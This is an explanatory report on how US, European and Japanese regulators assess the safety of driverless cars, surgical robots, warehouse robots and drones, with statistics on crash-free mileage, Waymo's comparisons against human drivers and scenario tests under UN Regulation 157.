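# What Evidence Regulators Have Accepted That Autonomous Vehicles, Robots and Drones Are Safe

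## How driverless cars, surgical robots, warehouse robots and drones get approved

Driverless cars, surgical robots, warehouse robots and drones move partly or wholly under software control, close enough to people to injure them. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplaces, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. These agencies work under laws written mostly for human drivers, surgeons, workers and pilots, and they accept very different evidence that a machine is safe.

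A product can reach the market by several routes. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator checks afterwards, if at all. American cars and most machinery in the European Union take this route. Europe and Japan use type approval for cars, in which an authority examines a design and approves it before sale. California issues permits that allow a particular company to test or run driverless vehicles on the state's roads. Medical devices that carry more than a low risk usually go through premarket review, in which the regulator reads the maker's evidence about a device and its intended use. Aviation authorities either certify an aircraft's design or authorise a particular operation with it.

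In several of these processes, nobody outside the company examines the software that determines how the machine moves, but people commonly call a machine that has completed any of them "certified" or "approved".

### Design domains, levels of automation and supervisors

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and places, in which it is designed to work. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, below a certain speed and without snow. The other three fields have close equivalents. The FDA reviews a surgical robot for stated uses, a warehouse robot's manual lists the floors and loads it can handle, and a drone operator's authorisation specifies the area of flight. Evidence of safety applies to the domain in which it was gathered, and that domain can change. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on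 Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how a small, low-speed service in one area can grow over the life of a vehicle into one with entirely different capabilities.

For cars, the engineering body SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation, which the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association describes as standard across the industry:

- **Level 0:** the person drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
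- **Level 1:** the car helps with either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the car handles both together while the driver watches the road throughout.
- **Level 3:** the car drives itself in limited conditions, and a person must take over when the system reaches its limits.
- **Level 4:** the car needs no person inside its design domain. If it meets something it cannot handle, it brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling over.
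- **Level 5:** the car could drive anywhere a person could. Nobody sells one.

NHTSA (2026), in a report to Congress, classes Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving systems" and Level 2 as a driver aid. The levels describe how driving is divided between person and machine, not how well the system drives, so a Level 4 car can drive worse than a Level 2 car on the same street. A maker sets the level when it decides what the system is for, and that choice has legal effects. California requires permits for autonomous vehicles only from Level 3 up, so a company whose system steers and brakes for a whole trip doesn't need one as long as a driver has to keep watching.

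For judging evidence, it is more useful to divide systems into supervised ones, in which a person is responsible from moment to moment for what the machine does, and unsupervised ones. A Level 2 car is supervised and a Level 4 robotaxi is not. Level 3 falls in between, because the person may look away but must take over when alerted. Most surgical robots are closely supervised, because the instruments follow the surgeon's hands. Many warehouse robots are unsupervised. People set their tasks, and barriers or automatic stops protect anyone who comes near. Drones usually have a remote pilot who is legally responsible for the flight, but on an automated delivery route that pilot may do little except monitor the aircraft, sometimes several at once.

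A safety record from supervised use reflects the performance of both the person and the machine. The supervisor catches some of the machine's mistakes before they cause accidents, so a good record does not show how safe the machine would be alone. Supervision can also add risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) cites studies in which drivers of Level 2 and 3 cars lost vigilance, failed to supervise the system properly or relied on it too much.

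### Driverless cars

Until 1966, American states regulated both the driver and the vehicle. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of that year gave the federal government power over vehicle safety, and NHTSA now writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These set minimum performance requirements for particular aspects of a car, such as braking and side-impact protection. According to NHTSA, the United States, unlike many other nations, does not require permits or type approval for vehicle equipment before it is sold. The manufacturer tests as it sees fit, certifies that the vehicle meets every applicable standard, and sells it without submitting test results to the agency for approval. If the certification proves wrong, the manufacturer may face civil penalties unless it exercised reasonable care.

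None of those standards covers how well software drives, as Owens (2025) points out in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. Owens, a former acting head of NHTSA, is now chief legal officer of the autonomous-vehicle developer Nuro and argues for federal rules that would let developers deploy at scale. Owens has an interest in the matter, but NHTSA also concedes that there is "no uniform approach to assess the safety performance" of automated vehicles on US roads, in its entry in the federal agenda of planned rules published by the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA can investigate a driving system and press for a recall once it is on the road. Before that, companies decide for themselves when their vehicles are safe enough, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough* (April 2025).

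Manufacturers have therefore certified most driverless cars as conventional cars. The Congressional Research Service found that most Level 4 deployments up to mid-2025 met the federal standards by keeping the steering wheel and pedals. Often one company builds and certifies an ordinary car, and another adds the sensors and computers. The second company must not disable the first company's safety features, but no federal standard specifies how well the added system must drive.

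Under self-certification, Tesla itself certified that its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, met all applicable standards. It began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA then opened an audit of about 1,000 of the vehicles to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's claim, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reported that the agency wanted to know, among other things, whether Tesla had concluded that some existing requirements do not apply to autonomous vehicles. The cars were carrying passengers before the regulator looked at the basis for their certification, which is normal in the American system. A ruling by NHTSA (2020) makes the check harder. It held that the test procedures in the standards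 bind only the agency's own compliance tests, and that a maker need not design a vehicle so that the agency can carry them out on it.

A federal standard for how driverless vehicles drive is at an early stage. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on one. It told Congress the same month that it was still developing test methods, including simulation and trials that mix virtual and real objects. The agenda scheduled a first notice, which would only ask for comments, for October 2026. In *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, Fischer (2026) interprets the plan as a possible first step towards mandatory certification. The national strategy published in September 2026 repeats the plan but creates no binding obligations.

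States decide who may drive on their roads, and some have used that power to fill the gap. California has gone furthest. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in sequence, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for commercial deployment. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now complete a minimum number of test miles at each stage and submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather. The permit decision does cover the vehicle's autonomous behaviour, but it rests largely on evidence the company has produced. In June 2025, by Owens's count, 30 companies held California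 permits to test with a person in the vehicle, 6 could test without one and 3 could deploy commercially. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules don't change, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Texas has required much less. For years its main conditions were such things as insurance and a recording device. A 2025 law added a state authorisation, which relies on the company's own statements of compliance.

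In Europe and Japan, makers must first get approval from an authority. They submit technical documents and sample vehicles, which the authority or a test organisation working for it examines. Where rules for automated driving exist, the examination includes the driving system. Germany and the EU issued such rules in 2022, though Owens noted in 2025 that they were largely untested and sharply limited the number of vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185, which countries adopted in June 2026, gives type-approval authorities common requirements. In addition to vehicle approval, a driverless service in Germany needs a state authority to approve its operating area, and the operator of a Level 4 service in Japan needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission.

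### Surgical robots

The FDA must authorise a surgical robot before it can be sold in the United States. Most makers apply by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. They submit a description of the robot, laboratory tests, software documentation and, for some devices, clinical data. The FDA "clears" these devices and reserves the word "approval" for a more demanding review of the highest-risk devices. In the EU, a private organisation designated by a government, called a notified body, usually examines the robot.

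The FDA's review covers a surgical robot's software as well as its arms and instruments, which makes it broader than American car certification. But most surgical robots make few decisions of their own. The surgeon sits at a console, and the robot reproduces the surgeon's hand movements at a smaller scale. Clearance shows that the robot follows commands faithfully and can serve its stated uses in trained hands, not that it can operate by itself. A few orthopaedic systems do cut bone automatically along a plan the surgeon has approved, so the review of those systems has to cover a limited autonomous action. The FDA does not license surgeons, and hospitals decide who may use the robot and after how much training.

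### Warehouse robots

No American agency has to approve a warehouse robot before a company switches it on. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It regulates the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Industry standards describe how makers and installers should assess risks and design protective stops, but they are voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes them binding. OSHA inspectors may use these standards to judge an employer's conduct, typically after a complaint or an injury.

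In the EU, makers of most machinery assess their own products, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For most machines, the mark is therefore the maker's own statement, though many buyers mistake it for an official approval. The new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment of certain safety components that rely on machine learning.

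Private test houses issue certificates for robot parts. The certificate often covers a safety function, which is a simple, separately verified part of the machine that stops or limits it whatever the main software does. A common example is a laser scanner that stops the robot when someone steps into its path. The certificate may not cover the software that chooses the route or picks the next box at all.

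### Drones

Aviation authorities assess the aircraft, the operator and the place of flight, and the weight they give each depends on the risk. In the United States, a business can fly a drone weighing under 55 pounds without an airworthiness certificate if the pilot has passed a knowledge test, keeps the drone in sight and obeys limits on height and location. Flights beyond the pilot's sight, such as deliveries, have required permission for the operation and either a certified design or an exemption from needing one. To get a design certified, the maker submits engineering documents and test flight results. European rules also get stricter as the risk rises. Low-risk flights need no prior authorisation, a national authority reviews the operator's risk assessment for medium-risk flights, and the riskiest flights need a certified aircraft.

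Regulators mostly assess a drone's autonomous behaviour as part of the whole aircraft. If a drone completes its test flights without a serious failure, its navigation software has worked in those conditions, whether or not anyone has examined the code. An authorisation to fly over empty fields is much weaker evidence about the software, since the authority may have relied on the absence of people below.

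| System | Who decides | What the maker or operator submits | Does the decision cover autonomous behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US federal | The maker; NHTSA can check later | A certification, without test results for approval | No; the standards cover brakes, lights, crash protection and other parts |
| Cars, California | The DMV, with a separate regulator for robotaxi services | Test miles and a safety case | Yes, largely on the company's evidence |
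| Cars, Europe and Japan | A type-approval authority, plus local permission for driverless services | Documents and vehicles for testing | Yes, where rules for automated driving exist |
| Surgical robots, US | The FDA, before sale | Comparison with an earlier device, laboratory tests, software documents, sometimes clinical data | The software is part of the review, but a surgeon usually controls the movements |
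| Warehouse robots, US and EU | The employer in the US; usually the maker in the EU | Nothing for prior approval in the US; a declaration and technical file in the EU | Seldom; the checks concentrate on stops, scanners and guards |
| Drones, US and EU | The aviation authority, except for low-risk flights | Flight tests and design documents, or a risk assessment of the operation | Partly, through tests of the whole aircraft or limits on where it flies |

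### Three questions about any piece of evidence

Approval routes differ so much that an approval's name is a poor guide to how much anyone knows about the machine. It helps to ask what was measured, over how many miles, hours or operations, and who checked the result.

Safety can be measured by harm itself, such as injuries, or by something that stands in for harm. California, for example, now collects figures on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. These events are far more common than serious crashes, so they provide information sooner, but someone still has to show that fewer of them means fewer injuries.

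Exposure is how much a system was used while its harms were counted, measured in miles, flight hours, operations or tasks. A count of harms means little without it. Between June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. These counts don't show which kind of system is safer, because they don't account for how far each kind drove, on what roads, or how completely its makers learned of its crashes.

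The maker, a firm the maker pays, a regulator or an independent researcher may check the safety evidence, and these categories overlap. The Congressional Research Service notes that universities and research institutes have often evaluated automated vehicles in partnership with the developers. Such work can be sound, and the developer may be the only party with the data. Outsiders need the same records of crashes and miles to repeat the calculation, so before relying on the result, it is worth checking whether the company has released those records.

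## Miles driven

The most direct way to judge a driverless car is to let it drive and count its crashes. This doesn't require understanding the software, and there is a long record of human driving for comparison. But in 2013 there were only 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet has to drive very far before its death count can show how safe it is.

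### What a record without crashes can prove

Suppose a car crashes at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, and one crash doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a crash is then e^(−rn), the Poisson formula for zero events. A dangerous car can get through a short test by luck, so statisticians look for the highest crash rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of no crashes. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives rn = 2.996, so r is about 3/n.

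If a vehicle drives *n* miles with no events, the 95% upper confidence bound on its event rate is about 3/*n* per mile. A car with a million crash-free miles might still crash as often as three times per million miles in the long run.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. They treated each mile as a separate trial, with probability R that no one is killed. The chance of *n* miles without a death is then R to the power *n*, so 95% confidence requires *n* to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(R). For events this rare, the 3/n rule gives the same answer. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average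 of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. The same method requires about 435 million miles if there is one death and about 580 million if there are two. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

Measuring a rate takes even longer. The margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events. Estimating a death rate to within 20% therefore takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that vehicles were safe in terms of deaths. Injuries are about 70 times more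 common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

Both calculations assume that the rate stays constant and that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. For example, ten million miles on dry suburban streets can't be used to estimate an upper limit on the crash rate in snow.

### California's mileage stages

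In April 2026, the California DMV set minimum test mileages far below these distances. The maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy commercially. For vehicles above 10,000 pounds, the minimum is 500,000 miles at each stage.

A typical American drives about 50,000 miles in four years. If a car covers that distance without an injury crash, the 3/n rule excludes only injury crash rates above 60 per million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where its cars run, so the car could still be about 16 times as dangerous as an average driver. An average driver would complete the distance without an injury crash 83% of the time, and a driver five times as dangerous would do so 39% of the time.

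| Miles without the event | Highest rate still plausible (95%) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 per million miles | California's minimum per stage, light vehicles |
| 500,000 | 6 per million | California's minimum per stage, heavy vehicles |
| 800,000 | 3.8 per million | Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes |
| 14 million | 0.21 per million | Waymo's human benchmark for serious-injury crashes |
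| 275 million | 0.011 per million | US road deaths in 2013 |

The first 50,000 miles prove even less than this about the software, since they are supervised.

In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV says that reaching the minimum mileage shows "sufficient experience to apply". The department never presented the thresholds as proof of safety, and it decides each case on the whole application. It took the figure for light vehicles from the test records of companies that had already won driverless permits. It based the figure for trucks on fleet mileage in other states and on their longer routes and higher speeds. The proposal set a lower minimum of 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles, which follow more limited routes. A company that already holds a driverless permit and wants to change its operating conditions would need 25,000 miles for a light vehicle or 250,000 for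 a heavy one.

The DMV also restricts where the miles are driven. Light vehicles must drive all of the first 50,000 miles in California, because the department considers places such as San Francisco unusually complex. A truck maker can drive up to 400,000 of its first 500,000 miles in other states if conditions there are the same or comparable. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines "comparable" by road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings, and leaves the department to decide whether conditions qualify.

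Along with their miles, applicants used to report every "disengagement", meaning every time someone switched the automated system off. Companies objected that this measure included precautionary and routine interventions. The DMV agreed that it had given little insight into safety, and replaced it with reports of only those system failures that prevent the system from driving reliably and force the test driver to take over.

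### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has by far the largest public record of driverless miles. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, counting crashes regardless of fault.

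| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's vehicles had 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused a serious injury or death, 95% below the benchmark of 0.21. They had 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, compared with a benchmark of 1.61.

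The published percentages imply that Waymo had 183 injury crashes, where average drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious-injury crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's crash rate per million miles is 0.58 to 0.78 for injury crashes and 0.002 to 0.032 for serious-injury crashes. Even the top of the serious-injury range is less than a sixth of the human benchmark, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either result. These intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for error in the benchmark.

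Much of the difference comes from crashes between cars crossing or turning at intersections. Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this type, and would have had 404 at the human rate. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, a much smaller percentage reduction, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

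*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of this analysis. It covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. Overall, Waymo had significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers, but the mileage was too low to give much chance of detecting a difference in the rarer types.

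### How the benchmark is built

Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while its estimate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The reduction looks larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles mainly because the human estimate is much higher there. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on how Waymo calculates that estimate.

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because its own record has one entry for each Waymo car that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes per million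 miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's record with the lower figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

Waymo next raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, since NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so it probably understates the human rate for those. It also concedes that a national correction may not fit a particular city.

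Waymo also reweights the human benchmark by area, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. If people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, a fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown gets a benchmark of five. The benchmark can therefore change as the fleet drives more in some areas and less in others. For serious-injury crashes, it was about 0.23 per million miles in Waymo's figures to March 2026, and 0.21 three months later. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison may make Waymo look safer or less safe than it is, depending on when its cars drive.

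Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked, because the police data it compares them with omit such vehicles too. As a result, the count excludes a crash in which a Waymo car causes two others to collide but isn't hit itself. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms the injury. If Waymo can't get the report before publication, it lists the severity as unknown, so the count of three serious crashes could rise.

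### Outside analyses and insurance claims

Waymo designed this comparison and would benefit from a favourable result, but it publishes the mileage, the federal report number of each crash and the data behind the area weights, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Critics have still asked for more independent evaluation (Quartz, 2026).

The most useful independent analysis so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) addresses the reporting problem by removing trivial crashes from the driverless total, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. The three researchers merged duplicates among all 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those under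 manual control and those that were not really crashes. They read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases that remained in dispute. Only 22% of the 736 met this standard, even with the "maybe" cases included.

Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. According to figures TechSpot reported, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. Allowing for chance, Waymo's rate could be between about 1.0 and 1.6. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to rear-end another vehicle but only 40% less likely to be hit from behind, which helps explain why front-to-rear crashes make up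 such a large share of the remaining crashes.

The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco, a 90% reduction, is for injury crashes over a longer period, and its benchmark is weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used one human rate for each urban area, which probably understates the reduction for a fleet that drives mostly in the dense centre. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single city's percentage.

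The study's method was independent, but it relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish and on crash accounts written by the companies. The researchers also acknowledge that the judgements about the crashes were subjective.

Insurance claims offer a different measure because they don't depend on anyone calling the police. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used liability claims to approximate the crashes for which a driver was responsible. Their first study, over 3.8 million driverless miles, found 76% fewer property-damage claims than among human drivers in the same postal areas, and no injury claims. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles and reported 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. These results support the crash data, though Waymo took part in both studies.

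### Which human driver?

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating this average is welcome but would still leave too many people dying on the roads.

Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. There is no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers either. This is a fair account of the data, but it doesn't show how a Waymo car compares with a careful professional driver. To match Waymo, such a driver would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average.

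Waymo's fleet is newer than most vehicles on the road, which could explain part of the result. The second Swiss Re study tested this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions barely changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injury. Robotaxis also often travel empty, which could lower their injury count. But airbags open whether or not there is a passenger, and crashes in which one opened fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

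The comparison supports the result only for surface streets in mapped cities with almost no snow. The result also reflects the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in ambiguous situations. A service with a low injury rate can still have a repeated fault that has not yet hurt anyone, such as Waymo's failures to stop for school buses.

### New software and rare deaths

Waymo changed its software and vehicles many times while the miles accumulated, so the results from the 271.3 million miles are an average over many versions, some long retired. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them by version would leave too few crashes for each. It also says researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' systems when studying features such as automatic braking.

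The evidence supports the first reply well. About 79% of the miles were driven after January 2025. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles and again, in a June 2026 update, at 220 million. Its percentages also imply a total of three serious-injury crashes by the end of March 2026 and the same total by the end of June. With no new serious-injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles in between, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.06 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. Unless cases of unknown severity change the count, that quarter alone shows that the recent fleet was better than average drivers at avoiding serious injuries.

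A newly released software version is harder to judge. The whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so it would need three or four weeks on the new version without a serious-injury crash to bring the upper bound on that version's serious-injury crash rate down to the human rate. The public would be sharing the road with the new software during those weeks.

The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to establish one. Its total is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it uses the death rate for all American roads and vehicles. Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes because its miles are still too few for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains three crashes. If none of them was fatal,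 Waymo would be within a few million miles of passing Kalra and Paddock's test. If all three were, its rate would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the national death rate of 2013. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of Level 4 vehicles in the federal reports to the end of 2024, but Waymo's 50 million miles in that period are enough to exclude only rates above 6 per 100 million.

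### What the miles did in regulation

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024. In those first years it drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix, 70,000 in San Francisco and 140,000 in Los Angeles. Seventy thousand miles without an injury crash would rule out only injury-crash rates above 43 per million miles. Waymo could point to its Phoenix record when it expanded in California, but the authorities that first let it operate could not have relied on the 271.3-million-mile record, because more than four-fifths of those miles came after 2024, when all four cities already had the service.

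Waymo uses its safety case to decide, before release, whether a new version is ready. It calls the later comparison of crash records "retrospective validation", which serves as a check on that process. Waymo argues that if versions that passed went on to crash rarely, there is more reason to trust the process for the next version and the next city. The argument is reasonable, and it is strongest where the new conditions resemble the old ones.

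Regulators can't yet make the same check on Waymo's competitors. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but neither company published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, which will make it possible to calculate crash rates for every company that operates there.

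## Scenario tests on tracks, roads and in simulation

Scenario-based testing means running an automated system through chosen situations and scoring how it responds. It can cover rare events, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, that a robotaxi may drive for months without encountering. On a test track, engineers can stage that event with a dummy and repeat it at different speeds in an afternoon. In simulation, they can run thousands of variations overnight. Regulators can examine the results before a fleet has a crash record, and European approval of driverless vehicles relies heavily on this kind of testing.

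### From a design domain to a test score

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the method for vehicles that need no driver in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. The maker starts from the operational design domain and lists the road users and objects the vehicle will meet there and what each might do. For example, a car ahead may brake, turn or pull out, and a pedestrian may cross away from a crossing. For each event, the maker writes down acceptable responses, such as yielding, slowing or stopping.

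The regulation sorts the resulting scenarios into three classes:

- **Nominal scenarios** are ordinary, foreseeable situations that call for normal driving.
- **Critical scenarios** call for an emergency response. They include very unlikely events and conditions that expose a weakness in the system, such as low sun shining into a camera.
- **Failure scenarios** begin when part of the driving system or the vehicle stops working.

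Engineers can find scenarios in recorded traffic and crash data, or derive them from expert analysis of what could go wrong. Recorded data can miss some dangers, so the regulation directs makers not to limit critical scenarios to values already seen in databases.

To turn a description like "a car cuts in" into a test, engineers choose variables, such as the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, and give each a range. Then they pick particular values from those ranges. The number of possible tests grows very quickly with the number of variables. Five variables with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, and ten variables make 10 billion.

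Testers can run most of these combinations only in simulation. They use tracks for dangerous events, with soft targets in place of people and cars, and public roads to see how the vehicle handles real junctions, signs and traffic. The basic measure is whether the vehicle hit anything, but testers also check whether it obeyed traffic rules and whether it braked unnecessarily. Under the EU rules, for example, a vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole cover or a small branch.

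### The cut-in test in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 turns scenarios into pass-or-fail tests for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that steers and controls speed on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), limited these systems to passenger cars and speeds of up to 60 km/h (37 mph). The amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h if the system can change lanes to reach a safe stopping place when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

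The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a car that cuts in from the next lane, the regulation defines "preventable" with a formula based on time to collision, which is the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a crash if

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

The formula follows from braking physics. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose a closing speed of v metres per second. Before that, it covers 0.35v metres while the system reacts and the brakes build up force. Adding the two distances and dividing by v gives the threshold.

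If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h, the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. The threshold is then 5.56/12 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the other car cuts in 6 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.08 seconds and a crash counts as avoidable. At 4 metres, the time is 0.72 seconds and the formula no longer requires the system to avoid the crash, though the system must still try to limit the danger.

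The EU regulation for fully automated vehicles uses a similar formula but assumes a total delay of about 0.25 seconds, which makes it slightly stricter. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, the formula assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, because harder braking could throw passengers to the floor. Such a vehicle therefore has to avoid a crash only when it gets much more warning.

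| Closing speed | UN No. 157: must avoid a crash above | Equivalent gap | EU, belted passengers | EU, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29.0 m | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The UN formula applies only if the other car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The formula's timing starts at that point. It does not cover a driver who cuts in and brakes at the same time, as people do when they are about to miss an exit. The system must still respond appropriately in such a case, but the maker and the test organisation have to decide what an appropriate response is.

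### The competent and careful driver

Where the UN regulation gives no formula, it compares the system with a "competent and careful human driver". It treats a crash as preventable if a simulation of such a driver would have avoided it, and it includes two models of that driver as guidance.

In the first model, the driver brakes but never steers. The model assumes that cars normally wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of their lane, so the driver notices a cut-in only once the other car has moved further than that. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

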